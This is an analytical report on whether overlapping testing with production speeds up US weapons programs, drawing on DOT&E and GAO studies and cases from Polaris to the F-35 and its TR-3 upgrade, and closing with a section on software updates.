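The researchers expected cost growth to be lowest with moderate overlap, because too little would prolong a program and too much would expose it to technical risk. The 28 programs with usable data did not fit that pattern. After the researchers excluded one extreme case, programs with less than 30 percent planned overlap had average cost growth of about 110 percent, compared with about 50 percent for the rest. The difference was statistically significant, but they seem to have chosen the 30 percent threshold after seeing where the data changed, so the test understates the likelihood of a chance result. They also cautioned that overlap might still raise costs in combination with other factors they had not identified.

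Cost growth is a poor proxy for delay. Among Glass's 14 programs, the correlation between the two is only about 0.19. In *A Systems Estimation Approach to Cost, Schedule, and Quantity Outcomes*, Williamson cites older studies that also disagree. One from 1989 linked cost growth to schedule slip, while Drezner and Smith found no link. Dwyer found an association in a larger set of programs, but could not tell whether delays raised costs, rising costs caused delays or something else caused both. Evidence that overlap does not raise costs is therefore weak evidence of whether it brings a weapon into service sooner.

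### The missing alternative plan

All these studies compare different weapons. Glass wanted Congress to request a second plan for the same weapon, with little or no overlap between testing and production. Comparing the two plans could provide better evidence.

Under his proposal, the Pentagon would update this plan as engineers learned more about the weapon. Concurrency would have failed if the updated plan showed a lower cost and an arrival date no later than the real program's. It would have worked if the updated plan showed a higher cost and a later date. The updates matter because a plan from the first day would omit problems that would have delayed either version. For example, an unexpected fault in a missile's guidance system takes time to fix whether or not the factory has started work.

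Congress had already required something similar for contracts that commit the Pentagon to buying a weapon for several years. The Pentagon had to estimate what the same purchases would cost under ordinary contracts, and analysts compared the two estimates to find the effect of the longer commitment. Glass acknowledged that a second schedule would take much more work than a simple measure of concurrency. It would still be an estimate, and the officials preparing it might favor the plan they had already chosen.

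Analysts can also use statistics to estimate what would have happened. Tate describes work by Bearden at the Aerospace Corporation, who scored the complexity of space probes using details such as destination, propulsion and instruments. The score was closely related to development time, so it could be used to estimate how long a new probe should take. Nearly all partial or complete mission failures occurred when NASA tried to build a probe faster than that estimate, though many rushed probes may still have succeeded. A single probe has no production run to overlap with its tests, but the method lets an analyst compare the time spent on a rushed project with the normal time for an equally complex one.

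A similar score for weapons would make it easier to separate the effect of overlap from the difficulty of the job. Tate tried two simple measures of complexity, the number of critical technologies in a program and the number of performance requirements. Programs with more of either tended to take longer to develop. But too few programs had technology counts for a reliable result, and requirements were related to development time only when defense budgets were growing.

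## When weapons programs run late, is testing the cause?

Comparing weapons programs leaves it unclear whether waiting for tests delays them. Another approach is to examine what held up each program that ran late. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) did this for 115 programs.

DOT&E's *Reasons Behind Program Delays* (2014) covers programs that ran at least six months late and whose full-rate production decision fell after 2000. DOT&E drew them from the 320 programs it was overseeing in April 2014, leaving out a few classified cases. The delays ranged from six months to 15 years, and some of the programs ended in cancellation. DOT&E recorded which of these causes contributed to each delay:

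| Cause | Programs | Share of the 115 |
|---|---|---|
| Faults found in testing | 87 | 76% |
| Funding, scheduling or management | 72 | 63% |
| Manufacturing, software or integration | 61 | 53% |
| Trouble conducting the tests | 26 | 23% |

The counts add up to 246 because most programs had more than one cause of delay. The F-22 fighter, for example, appears in three rows because budget changes stretched its schedule, the contractor had trouble making parts from composite materials, and developmental tests found structural problems in the tail.

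Of the 87 programs in which testing found faults, 38 had faults only in developmental tests, 17 only in operational tests and 32 in both. "Trouble conducting the tests" covers obstacles that were usually beyond the program manager's control, such as a missing target or a broken instrument. Sixteen of the 26 programs with such trouble belonged to the Navy, which often had to wait for ships or targets. All 26 also had at least one other cause of delay.

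In DOT&E's *FY 2014 Annual Report*, the Director drew a blunt conclusion: "fixing the deficiencies causes delays, not the testing".

### The 2011 reviews

The 2014 study updated work that began after some program managers complained that testers were adding requirements, cost and time to their programs. Ashton Carter, then the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer, appointed an independent team to investigate, while testing officials reviewed 40 programs that had run well behind schedule. Carter and J. Michael Gilmore, the test director, reported both sets of results in a joint memorandum from the Office of the Secretary of Defense, *Test and Evaluation of Defense Programs* (2011).

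Of the 40 programs, 7 lost time to testing itself and 37 to problems that testing found. Testing itself was never a principal cause of delay. The independent team found "no significant evidence" that testers typically added unplanned requirements, cost or time. Kathleen Paige, a retired rear admiral, led that team, according to the press account *DoD testers not to blame for delays*.

Later that year, Gilmore's *Key Issues Causing Program Delays in Defense Acquisition* extended the review to 67 programs that had run late or far over budget. Tests had found performance problems in 56 of them, and trouble conducting the tests had delayed 8. Only one program, an Army battlefield command system, was late purely because of a test. It lost a year because the unit due to test it had been sent overseas.

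The same system is among the 115 programs in the 2014 study, yet DOT&E reported in that study that trouble with tests was never the sole cause of a delay. Classifying the causes of delays evidently involves some judgment. The reviews also share many programs, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

### Can testing be separated from fixing?

In the break-even formula, S is the time spent waiting for tests and E is the time spent repairing a fault that they find. DOT&E argues that late programs lose much more time to E than to unexpected increases in S. The program for MALD, a small decoy that an aircraft launches to confuse enemy air defenses, had both kinds of delay. DOT&E's *Reasons Behind Program Delays*, the 2011 slides behind the 40-program review, explains that only one US range had the electronic equipment to test the decoy. The range was short of qualified staff, and analyzing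 and distributing the data took more than two months. Those delays count toward S. But the tests also uncovered two ways the decoy could fail that, in DOT&E's view, nobody would otherwise have discovered until the first day of combat. Repairing those faults would have taken time whenever they appeared.

The argument is weaker for faults that the military would have tolerated. The National Research Council found that the services often field systems without correcting the faults that operational tests reveal. If a service would have fielded a weapon with a fault, stopping to fix it delays the weapon. The delay may well be worthwhile, and Gilmore wrote that a properly functioning system should take time to correct serious problems. But a competitor who cares only about the date of first use would count that time as lost to testing.

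Repairs also create more testing. On one Navy missile-warning system, engineers had to repeat tests after every software update, and each update took six to eight weeks on average to make and clear for flight. Each hour of test flight produced ten terabytes of data to analyze. DOT&E did not list this program among those with trouble conducting tests, although part of its six-month delay clearly went to testing.

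When a schedule leaves no time for repairs, almost any problem found in testing will cause a delay. DOT&E wrote that the schedule for Global Hawk, an unmanned spy plane, "allowed no time to fix deficiencies" found in developmental testing, so nearly every problem pushed back the operational tests. Carter and Gilmore said in 2011 that programs also often lacked the money and contract flexibility to respond to problems found in testing.

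Too little testing can also cause delays. Starting in 2010, the Army tried four times to install an upgrade to its database of fingerprints and other biometric records, and each time had to go back to the old version. DOT&E put much of the blame on developmental tests that were neither rigorous nor realistic. The database had operated for ten years without an independent operational test. Two military commands then asked DOT&E to oversee one. The Army finished the test in 2014 and deployed the upgrade. Program officials told GAO that DOT&E had helped to get the system tested and deployed when they needed it.

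### Limits of the delay studies

All these studies measure delay against a plan that already includes time for tests. Suppose a program sets aside 12 months for operational testing and the tests take 12 months. DOT&E would record no delay from testing, even though a rival that skipped the tests might field its weapon a year earlier. The studies answer the program managers' complaint that testers make programs late, but they do not measure S, which is a full year in this example.

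DOT&E's totals also count each cause once, no matter how much delay it added. The first THAAD missile-defense units, for example, reached the Army ten years late. The test program stopped for five of those years while engineers redesigned the missile. After flight tests resumed, a shortage of targets contributed to a further two-year delay.

DOT&E tried to link causes to the length of delays using a regression, which estimates how each cause relates to length when the others are held constant. The table shows the p-value for each cause. A p-value is the probability of finding a relationship at least this strong if there were really none, so a smaller value is stronger evidence of a relationship.

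| Cause | p-value |
|---|---|
| Manufacturing, software or integration | 0.001 |
| Funding, scheduling or management | 0.08 |
| Faults found in operational testing | 0.11 |
| Faults found in developmental testing | above 0.30 |
| Trouble conducting the tests | above 0.30 |

These statistics only weakly support Gilmore's claim that faults found in testing significantly affect the length of a delay, although he cited them as evidence for it. DOT&E treated p-values below 0.10 as particularly good evidence, and neither kind of fault has one that low. The length of a delay is most clearly linked to manufacturing and software problems. A high p-value also does not prove that trouble conducting tests adds no time, especially with only 26 such programs.

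DOT&E's list gives a rounded delay for each program, which allows a simpler comparison. The 26 programs that had trouble conducting tests ran an average of 2.9 years late, compared with 3.9 years for the other 89. Trouble conducting tests therefore doesn't appear to go with unusually long delays, though it may still have caused some of the 2.9 years.

The 2014 study covered only late programs, which makes its 76 percent figure hard to interpret. If testers also found serious faults in three-quarters of the programs that finished on time, such faults would not explain why some programs ran late and others did not. DOT&E published no comparable figure for programs that finished on time. The study also excluded delays shorter than six months, so it would often miss a delay of a few weeks spent waiting for a test range.

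DOT&E was also judging its own work, and about five weeks before the joint memorandum appeared it had titled a briefing "Testing Doesn't Cost, It Pays" (DOT&E, 2011). It is some reassurance that Carter signed the memorandum, since he was responsible for buying weapons and had less reason to defend testers. The independent team reported to him too, but it relied on interviews with senior officials and did not reconstruct the schedules. An outside audit is therefore useful.

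### Do testers demand too much?

Congress directed GAO to examine disputes between DOT&E and the programs it oversaw in fiscal years 2010 to 2014. The military services told GAO that 42 of 454 programs had had significant disputes over operational testing. During those years DOT&E approved 620 test plans and rejected 14 test documents. GAO studied ten of the most serious disputes and found considerable actual or potential effects on cost or schedule in three.

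Two of those three disputes were mainly about money. In one, DOT&E wanted the Navy to test a new destroyer's defenses by fitting out an unmanned ship and firing missiles at it, at an estimated cost of $320 million to $470 million. The other led the Pentagon to provide about $491 million for better electronic warfare testing of the F-35 and other systems.

The third concerned time. DOT&E wanted the Navy to set off an explosive charge underwater near its new aircraft carrier, the *Gerald R. Ford*, before the ship's first deployment. The test would show which systems could not withstand the shock. GAO reported that the test could delay deployment by one to six months, even if the carrier passed. The Navy first proposed to test the next carrier instead, five to seven years later, and then offered to test the *Ford* after its first deployment. The two sides had not settled the matter when GAO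 published its audit.

In some of the ten cases, service officials said DOT&E was demanding more tests than it needed to judge the weapon, or more than the program had the resources to run. GAO found that DOT&E had "valid and substantive" concerns in every case. One case involved an armored vehicle that lays temporary bridges. The Army planned to have soldiers lay and recover the bridge 36 times. DOT&E calculated that it needed at least 65 repetitions to judge whether the vehicle was effective, and the Army raised its plan to at least 66.

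DOT&E sometimes asked for less demanding requirements. The Air Force wanted a new radar to run for an average of 720 hours between critical failures. DOT&E objected that nobody had justified this figure and that the radar would probably not reach it. The Air Force lowered the requirement to 495 hours. The change delayed its request for bids by about three months, but officials on both sides thought the radar would benefit in the long run.

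Even when DOT&E's concern was valid, another approach might have addressed it faster than the test it preferred. GAO also cautioned that its ten cases do not represent all disputes. And a count of disputes leaves out cases where a program manager thought a test was unnecessary but ran it without objecting.

Even a close study could not always establish who caused a delay. Officials in charge of a new Marine Corps helmet reported losing about 12 months during operational testing, and partly blamed DOT&E's new rules for testing helmets. DOT&E attributed most of the delay to manufacturing problems and to extra tests the program chose to run. Both accounts have some support. The helmet failed its first test partly because of the test methods, passed a second, and then failed another after a manufacturing change weakened it.

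### Late decisions and early use

More than half of the delays in DOT&E's 2014 study were to the full-rate production decision, and only about a fifth were to initial operational capability. A delay to the full-rate decision may matter little to the people waiting for a weapon, because the military can keep buying weapons in smaller lots and sending them to units while the decision is pending.

The MQ-9 Reaper, an armed drone, shows how far apart the two dates can be. More than seven years after the planned date, the Air Force had still not made a full-rate production decision. The drone had failed to meet all its main requirements in operational testing, and the Air Force had redesigned it and kept adding features. But the Air Force bought a lot of aircraft nearly every year from fiscal year 2004, and DOT&E noted that deliveries were unaffected. The Air Force eventually dropped the full-rate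 decision because it would have bought nearly all the drones before testers could finish evaluating the redesign.

A late decision can still be expensive. GAO reported that a Marine Corps radar program expected to miss lower unit costs after its full-rate decision slipped by about two years. But the MQ-9's seven-year delay did not mean seven years without the drone.

The military can also test a system that it fields early. In 2008 the Secretary of Defense ordered the Army to rush another drone, the Gray Eagle, to troops in combat. The Army tested it while the first units were training to deploy. According to DOT&E, this added no time to the schedule and gave the program useful information about the drone's reliability. The decision on full-rate production came four years late, but the first unit had deployed in July 2009, about three years before initial operational testing.

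The program with the longest delay in the 2014 study was the PAC-3 version of the Patriot, which shoots down missiles and aircraft. In operational tests in 2002, it did not meet all its main requirements, and the Army postponed the decision on full-rate production. The manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, told FlightGlobal that five of the six new missiles fired had worked and that most of the problems were elsewhere in the system. By 2014 the decision was at least 15 years behind schedule.

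The new missile was used in the 2003 invasion of Iraq despite the delay. Late in 2002 the Pentagon decided to buy more of the missiles, 208 over two years, and early in 2003 Flight International reported that units equipped with them were on their way to the Gulf. During the invasion that spring, Patriot units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The Defense Science Board (2005) counted eight successes and one probable success. The new missile accounted for two of the nine, according to the Arms Control Association.

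Patriot units also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* identifies the aircraft as an American and a British fighter. The PAC-3 was fielded before it had passed its tests, but the Defense Science Board could not determine the exact causes of the deaths. It found that the electronic system for recognizing friendly aircraft had performed very poorly, that Patriot units had too little information from other air defenses, and that their crews had learned to trust largely automatic software.

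These weaknesses extended well beyond the new missile, so holding it back until it passed its tests might not have prevented the deaths. The military had also seen the recognition system perform poorly in many training exercises, and the board was puzzled that this had never led to a robust fix. More testing would have done little to fix that fault unless someone had acted on the results.

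## Why did some rushed programs succeed while others lost years?

The PAC-3 reached the Army in time for a war, but other programs that began production early spent years on repairs, and some never delivered a usable weapon. To help explain the difference, the table compares five Cold War programs by what overlapped, when a serious fault surfaced, how long the repair took, and when the military had a system it could depend on.

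| Program | What overlapped | When a serious fault surfaced | Repair | Dependable system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pershing I missile | Production approval came over two years before field tests | No major fault reported | None reported | About when planned |
| Polaris submarine missile | Missile, submarine and production advanced together | After fielding, in the warheads | Several years | On patrol from 1960, but with doubtful warheads |
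| C-5 cargo plane | Production began before structural tests ended | July 1969, about a year into production | New wings, finished in 1987 | Limited loads from 1970, full loads by 1987 |
| B-1B bomber | Production approval came three years before operational tests | Several years into production | Never complete | In service from 1986, without the planned defenses |
| DIVAD anti-aircraft gun | Production began well before tests ended | During tests, with production under way | None | Never |

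### Missiles and helicopters that arrived early

Glass lists Pershing I, a mobile Army missile of the 1960s, among the successes of concurrency. The missile met its most important goals without significant delays or cost increases. Glass took that verdict from a 1970 report by the Blue Ribbon Defense Panel, which recommended a general rule against concurrency. If the Army had waited for field tests even to begin, it would have approved production at least two years later, but nobody recorded how much later the first unit would have been ready.

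Polaris, the first US ballistic missile launched from submarines, entered service about three years ahead of the Navy's original plan. The Navy had aimed for 1963 but moved the date to 1960 after the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite, and the first submarine armed with Polaris went on patrol in November 1960. The Navy met the new date partly by accepting a range of about 1,200 nautical miles for the first missiles instead of the 1,500 it wanted. The longer-range version followed in 1962. Builders also saved time by inserting a missile section into an attack submarine already under construction.

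The Defense Science Board, which favored overlap, cited Polaris as a success, and it was one if judged by the date of its first patrol. But many of the early warheads later proved defective, and repairs continued into the second half of the 1960s. Unlike most other weapons, the missile could still deter an attack as long as Soviet leaders believed it worked.

The word "concurrency" comes from the Air Force's ballistic missile program of the 1950s. *History of Concurrency* (Foote, 1986), a thesis based on historical research and interviews with 20 program managers, found that the word once meant a special way of managing the most urgent programs. Officials later used it for any overlap between development and production. It also meant developing a back-up technology in parallel with the main one. According to Lofgren, who writes a blog on weapons buying, scientific advisers recommended an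 alternative to the Atlas missile in 1954 because they worried about its design. The Air Force went on to develop a second missile, Titan, alongside Atlas.

Two Army helicopters of the 1960s allow a closer comparison, because the Army wanted both as armed escorts for its transports. Engineers built the Cobra around the engine, transmission and rotor of the Huey, which was already in service. According to Glass, a prototype flew in September 1965 after six months of development. The Army signed a production contract six months later and began deploying Cobras in the fall of 1967.

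The Cheyenne was a new and much faster design with an unusual rigid rotor. The Army ordered 375 of them in January 1968, canceled the order the next year after a fatal crash and other technical problems, and ended the program in 1972. Both programs hurried into production, but the Cobra was much easier to design.

### Planes and guns that needed rebuilding

Glass judged the C-5 only moderately difficult technically, but the Air Force moved its service date from 1972 to 1969 and shortened development to fit. The wings cracked six months after the Air Force agreed to buy a second batch. The first planes joined an operational unit in 1970, about two years ahead of the original date, but had to carry lighter loads to protect their wings.

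Those two years of early service and the limited planes both had some value. In October 1973, C-5s carried nearly half of the cargo the US Air Force flew to Israel during its war with Egypt and Syria. But the Air Force did not finish replacing the wings until 1987, 15 years after the date in the original, unhurried plan. The delay was partly the Air Force's own choice, because it tried smaller fixes first.

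The B-1B reached its first squadron in October 1986, on schedule and five years after officials approved production. If production had waited for operational tests to start, the bomber would probably have arrived about three years later. By 1988 the Air Force had all 100 of its B-1Bs, but their electronic defenses still did not work as planned. The plane first flew in combat in December 1998. Glass wrote only that concurrency might have created or worsened some of the B-1B's problems. Engineers tried for years to fix the jamming system and could not, so a slower program might not have fixed it either, but fewer than 100 finished bombers would have needed the fix.

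DIVAD shows the risk of relying too much on proven parts. Its designers combined an existing tank chassis and Swedish guns with a radar adapted from the F-16 fighter. Each part had worked elsewhere, but the radar struggled to distinguish low-flying helicopters from ground clutter. After the program was cancelled in 1985, the Army had to choose another weapon and lost all the time it had saved by overlapping development and production.

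### The F-35

The F-35 has the longest and best-documented history of any concurrent program. In October 2001, Lockheed Martin began full development of three versions of the stealth fighter, for the Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps. GAO's *Joint Strike Fighter* (2006) shows how far ahead of flight tests the Pentagon then planned to place orders.

| Year | Planned total of aircraft ordered | Planned share of flight tests finished |
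|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 5 | 1% |
| 2009 | 70 | 13% |
| 2011 | 190 | 56% |
| 2013 | 424 | 98% |

The 424 aircraft would cost about $49 billion. GAO advised the Pentagon to delay production until flight tests showed that the plane worked. The Pentagon replied that its plan already balanced the risks and that further limits were unnecessary.

Officials had several reasons for the overlap. A steep rise in production would let workers learn quickly and lower the price of each plane, according to FlightGlobal. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Struggling for Altitude* warned in 2006 that too much caution could eliminate the fighter's low unit cost, one of its main selling points. Officials also believed the design was already mature, so early planes would need only modest rework.

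That belief was wrong. In November 2011, a panel of five acquisition experts found that problems were still emerging at a rate "more typical of early design experience", according to a leaked copy of the panel's review quoted in Australian Aviation's *Too Much Too Soon?* The Pentagon had ordered 58 planes and intended to order another 485 before tests ended. The panel recommended holding orders at 30 a year until Lockheed Martin could show that the design was mature. Three months later Frank Kendall, the Pentagon's acting head of acquisition, called the overlap between testing and production "acquisition malpractice", according to Spinney (2013), a longtime critic of the program.

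Officials had underestimated the chance of a serious fault (p in the break-even formula) and perhaps also the time a late repair would take (L).

#### What the retrofits cost

In June 2012 GAO counted at least $373 million in costs from concurrency on the first four batches of F-35s, which contained 63 aircraft. The next year it raised that estimate to $900 million, or about $14 million a plane, and expected another $827 million for the following six batches, according to Fox Business' *Retrofits to add $1.7 billion to cost of F-35*. The Pentagon's later estimates were similar. The first was $1.69 billion, including $500 million for faults that nobody had found yet, according to Drew in FlightGlobal, and the next, a year later, was $1.76 billion, according to Inside Defense.

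These sums are less than half a percent of the $394 billion that the Pentagon expected at the end of 2023 to spend buying F-35s, so supporters of concurrency can fairly say that retrofits did not ruin the program. But the estimates leave out planes that the military might decide not to repair. *21 Billion Worth of F-35 Concurrency Orphans*, by POGO, a group that campaigns against wasteful government spending, identified 108 early Air Force jets that would never be fully capable of combat without further upgrades. It put their price at about $14 billion, not counting engines. In 2013 GAO reported that the services were also spending about $8 billion to extend the lives of older aircraft and buy new ones to cover the gap left by the F-35's delays.

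#### How late it was

| Milestone | Early plan | Actual date |
|---|---|---|
| Initial operational capability, Marine Corps | 2010 | July 2015 |
| Initial operational capability, Air Force | 2011 | August 2016 |
| Initial operational capability, Navy | 2012 | February 2019 |
| End of initial operational testing | 2013 | September 2023 |
| Full-rate production decision | About 2013 | March 2024 |

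The Marine Corps version slipped by 50 to 67 percent of its planned development time, depending on which month in 2010 the planners meant. A slip of that size is not unusual for a major weapon, and Glass's four highly concurrent programs averaged 50 percent. The Marine Corps also started with interim software that allowed only some of the planned weapons and maneuvers, so these percentages understate the delay in reaching the full planned capability.

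GAO concluded in 2012 that most of the program's instability came from overlapping development, testing and production. But by March 2006, before production was due to begin, the expected end of development had slipped five years from the first estimates, so overlap between testing and production cannot have caused that delay. The aircraft was very ambitious, with three versions, stealth and new sensors, and it would probably have been late under any plan.

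The Marine Corps gained at most about eight years, from July 2015 to September 2023, by using the F-35 before operational testing ended. The true gain is smaller, because a program that could not field the plane until testing ended would have had more reason to finish its tests. Testing ended so late partly because a simulator the testers needed was years behind schedule. No source estimates how soon the F-35 would have been ready with less overlap between development and production, so the months lost to rework cannot be compared with the months gained.

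The simulator also held up the full-rate decision, according to Defense One (2022), while the program kept buying up to 152 planes a year. That decision is supposed to separate testing from mass production, but by the time approval came, Lockheed Martin had already been producing the plane for nearly 13 years, in 15 batches.

#### The TR-3 upgrade

The program then repeated the overlap with an upgrade called Technology Refresh 3, or TR-3, a set of new computers, memory and cockpit displays that many later improvements depend on. The program planned to move the existing software onto the new computers and switch the production line over in time for deliveries in July 2023. Lockheed Martin switched the line, but the software did not work properly on the new hardware. The services refused to accept the planes for a year, and the company parked them while it kept building more.

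In July 2024 the services agreed to take the jets with a reduced version of the software, which disabled some combat functions that older F-35s had. DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)* noted that pilots could use the new jets for training. According to GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2025), all 110 planes that Lockheed Martin delivered in 2024 were late, by an average of 238 days, up from 61 days the year before. TR-3 was the main cause, although parts shortages contributed. The government withheld about $5 million for each plane that was not ready for combat.

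The US services had received 158 TR-3 jets by the end of September 2025, but none was capable of combat, the Pentagon's test office (DOT&E) reported in *F-35 Lightning II* in March 2026. Program officials told GAO they expected the first combat-capable deliveries in 2026, about three years late. Overlap kept the factory running and gave the services planes to train in, but it replaced a working configuration on the production line with one that did not work. The alternative was to keep building the older configuration until TR-3 was ready. Neither GAO nor DOT&E estimates what that would have cost or says whether suppliers could still have made the older parts.

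TR-3 also slowed work on the older jets. DOT&E found that the program could not fix the software for existing planes and develop software for the new computers at the same time. One update for the older planes, 30R08, was supposed to need three versions and reach the fleet 15 months after its first test flight. It went through at least 13 versions and had still not reached the fleet more than 45 months after that flight. Many of the faults testers reported were in functions that had worked in earlier software. The break-even formula leaves out the time lost when repairing one product takes engineers away from the next.

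#### Is it dependable yet?

By March 2025 Lockheed Martin had asked the government to accept 830 different kinds of departure from the contract's specifications, and 475 were still unresolved, some after 15 years. The departures included parts that cracked early or would need replacing before the required 8,000 flight hours. Program officials told GAO that these problems were largely due to the deliberate choice of concurrency, because durability tests found many of them after production had begun.

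GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026) found that F-35s could perform at least one of their missions 67 percent of the time in fiscal year 2021, but only 44 percent of the time in 2025. The share of time they could perform all of their missions fell from 38 to 25 percent. GAO linked the decline mainly to a lack of spare parts and heavy reliance on contractors, so concurrency does not explain all of it. Still, more than a decade after the Marine Corps declared the plane ready, it is hard to name a date when it became dependable.

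Outsiders now have less information about the F-35 program. GAO completed its 2026 review of F-35 production, but the Pentagon withheld the whole report from the public for the first time in more than two decades (Allison 2026, *Britain has not seen suppressed American F-35 report*).

### Missile defense under a declared threat

In December 2002 President George W. Bush ordered the military to field a defense against long-range missiles by 2004, because officials expected countries such as North Korea to acquire such missiles. The system, called Ground-based Midcourse Defense, consists of interceptor rockets in silos in Alaska and California. Each carries a "kill vehicle" meant to destroy an incoming warhead by colliding with it in space.

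Crews lowered the first interceptor into its silo in July 2004. In flight tests that December and the following February, the interceptor failed to launch. This type of interceptor first hit a target in September 2006, 26 months after fielding began.

The Missile Defense Agency then did the same with an improved kill vehicle. It began fielding the vehicle in 2008, before any intercept test. The vehicle failed both of its tests in 2010 and did not hit a target until June 2014. By 2013, according to GAO, the cost of proving the vehicle and fixing the interceptors already built had grown from $236 million to more than $1.2 billion.

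Defenders of the decision argue that an unreliable defense is better than none. The system had hit its target in a little over half of its tests by the end of 2023. If each interceptor has an independent 50 percent chance of hitting, firing four at one warhead gives a 94 percent chance of at least one hit. But the shots are not independent if all four interceptors share a design fault, and testing before fielding is meant to catch such faults.

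The value of the time gained depends on when the threat appears. North Korea did not test a missile capable of reaching the United States until July 2017, 13 years after the first interceptor went into its silo. Officials could not have known this in 2002, but they had time to test both models before fielding them.

### A torpedo that nobody had tested properly

The US Navy was not rushed when it developed the Mark 14, its main submarine torpedo of the Second World War, in peacetime during the 1930s. It still avoided realistic live firings, largely because torpedoes were expensive and the new exploder was secret.

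When the United States entered the war in December 1941, the torpedo had three serious faults. It ran about ten feet too deep. Its magnetic exploder, designed to go off beneath a ship's hull, often fired too early or not at all. Its contact exploder tended to jam when the torpedo hit a ship squarely. Each fault helped hide the next, since a torpedo that passed far below a ship did not test its contact exploder.

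Submarine crews reported the failures early, but the Navy's Bureau of Ordnance tended to blame their aim. In June 1942 officers in Australia fired torpedoes through a fishing net to measure how deep they ran, and the bureau accepted the result in August. Admiral Chester Nimitz ordered his fleet to switch off its magnetic exploders in June 1943. That summer, engineers in Hawaii dropped dummy warheads onto steel plates and fired live torpedoes at a cliff. They found the fault in the contact exploder within weeks, and submarines were carrying a corrected version by the fall.

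Reliable torpedoes therefore arrived about 22 months into the war, although the decisive tests took days or weeks. Most of the delay came from failing to recognize the faults, and much less from repairing them, so L, the time lost to a late repair, has to include the time it takes to recognize a fault. Faults are harder to diagnose in combat than on a test range, because the crew, the weather or the enemy could also have caused a miss.

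### What can early use teach?

Supporters of concurrency have a stronger argument than the time it saves. *In Praise Of Concurrency*, published by the Lexington Institute, a think tank that has received money from defense contractors, argues that early production exposes manufacturing problems while engineers can still change the design. It also argues that workers improve with practice, which lowers the price of later units, and that users find improvements and new tactics that no test would have revealed. The article appeared around the time the Marine Corps declared the F-35 ready, and it counts that date as a benefit of concurrency. But it concedes that a plane with three versions and so much new technology was not the best choice for the method.

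Its other example is the Littoral Combat Ship, a small, fast warship. The Navy planned to fit each ship with one of three swappable sets of equipment, for hunting mines, hunting submarines or fighting small boats. It bought two designs and started building both before the equipment was ready. According to the Lexington Institute, the Navy used what it learned from sending the first ships out early to change the design, the equipment and the way it ran the ships. The two builders also became efficient enough to lower their prices, so the Navy could afford to keep buying both designs.

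The claim about learning is plausible, and the Navy did change how it crewed and maintained the ships. But the article also said that the early problems were nearly all solved and that all three sets of equipment would be ready the next year. The Navy gave up on the submarine-hunting set in 2022, and the mine-hunting set wasn't ready until 2023. In early 2021, the Navy also stopped accepting new ships of one of the two designs because of a defect in the gears that link the ship's engines.

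The Navy retired the first ship of each design in 2021, after 13 and 11 years, although it had built them to last about 25. It had kept them mainly for testing and decided that upgrading them to match later ships wasn't worth the money. It retired the *Sioux City*, a much later ship, in 2023 after less than five years. Other ships remain in service, and in 2025 the first one with the mine-hunting set went to the Persian Gulf.

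The first two ships may have been worth building as expensive prototypes, but the Navy ordered many more before it had learned what it could from them. Early use is most informative when a few units go into service and the builder waits for the results before making the rest.

### Which conditions separated the programs?

Most of the successful programs started with a limited goal. Polaris started with a shorter range, and the Cobra was a modified version of a helicopter already in use. In 2006, GAO argued for the same approach to fighters. The F-16 reached its first users about four years after development began, and the Air Force then improved it in stages over about 30 years. The F-35 was supposed to gain its full abilities in a single 12-year program, and the Marine Corps waited almost 14 years for a limited version. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the F-16 was a much simpler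 plane, but GAO's point was also that a simpler first version would have been quicker to build and test.

Mature technology helped the Cobra, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient for success. Polaris and the early Air Force missiles needed major technical advances and still arrived quickly, while DIVAD failed even though it used existing parts. Success may depend instead on whether all the parts have worked together before, which engineers cannot learn by testing them separately.

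A program that overlaps testing with production despite immature technology can still save time if it develops a back-up design in parallel. In the earlier worked example, overlap lost time when the chance of a serious fault was 60 percent. If a developer pursues two designs, each with that chance of a serious fault, and the faults are independent, both designs will have one in only 36 percent of cases, below the break-even point of 47 percent. The calculation assumes that the developer can switch designs without delay. It also ignores the cost of the second design, and that cost is why back-ups are rare outside the most urgent programs. The F-35 had a second engine in development until the Pentagon canceled it in 2011 to save money.

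Testing components before the first full trial helped Polaris, whose engineers launched dummy missiles from tubes on land before anyone fired a real one from a submarine. Such tests can be cheap, as the Mark 14 shows. In the TR-3 upgrade, by contrast, Lockheed Martin found that the main processor's design was immature only after its supplier had begun delivering late, defective units. The company then increased testing and oversight of the supplier, and by July 2025 officials said the processor was no longer causing delays.

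The number of units built before testing ends has the clearest link to how long repairs take. The Air Force had 100 bombers with faulty defenses and a whole fleet of cargo planes with weak wings. The US services had received 812 F-35s by September 2025, a third of the number they intend to buy, and the program was still fixing faults from its earliest batches. The first Polaris missiles were relatively easy to replace, and by the end of 1965 the Navy had withdrawn all of them and put newer versions in the same submarines. The same fault causes much less delay in a unit that will soon be replaced than in a plane meant to fly for decades.

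Urgency makes these comparisons harder to interpret, as it did the statistical ones, because the early missile programs also had presidential backing and generous budgets. The managers in Foote's study mostly supported concurrency, but only when a threat to national security made it necessary.

Famous cases are also weak evidence of how often overlap works, because people remember the B-1B for its problems and Polaris for its success. There are enough well-known weapons to support a case that rushing works or that it fails. The CH-47 helicopter, which Glass classified as highly concurrent, slipped by only 22 percent and is rarely cited by either side. Even the classification can be doubtful. Glass recorded no planned overlap for the F/A-18 fighter, yet Conahan wrote that it entered production with too little operational testing and then needed expensive retrofits.

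## Does the record change for software and military AI?

Most of the expensive repairs in those programs involved hardware, such as cracked wings or changes to aircraft that had already left the factory. Software is easier to repair in use, because a developer can send one correction to every copy. In the invented example used with the break-even formula, refitting units in the field took 17 of the 20 weeks of a late repair. If a corrected version could reach every unit overnight, a late repair would take about as long as an early one. Overlapping tests with deployment would then save about 8 weeks on average, the full length of the tests, no matter how likely a fault was.

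That result depends on nothing else slowing down the late repair.

### The case for updating in use

Supporters of continuous updating also argue that use reveals faults that tests miss. The National Research Council's *Testing of Defense Systems in an Evolutionary Acquisition Environment* (2006) reports that weapons typically ran two to four times longer before their first failure in developmental tests than in operational ones. Controlled tests can therefore make a system look more reliable than it is, even when they take a long time. The council recommended using data from versions already in use to design and test later ones.

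Small releases also limit rework. If a fault appears after a release that changed one thing, engineers know where to look, and users can go back to the previous version. Users of the Army's biometric database kept a working system through four failed upgrades by going back to the old version, but they waited years for the new one.

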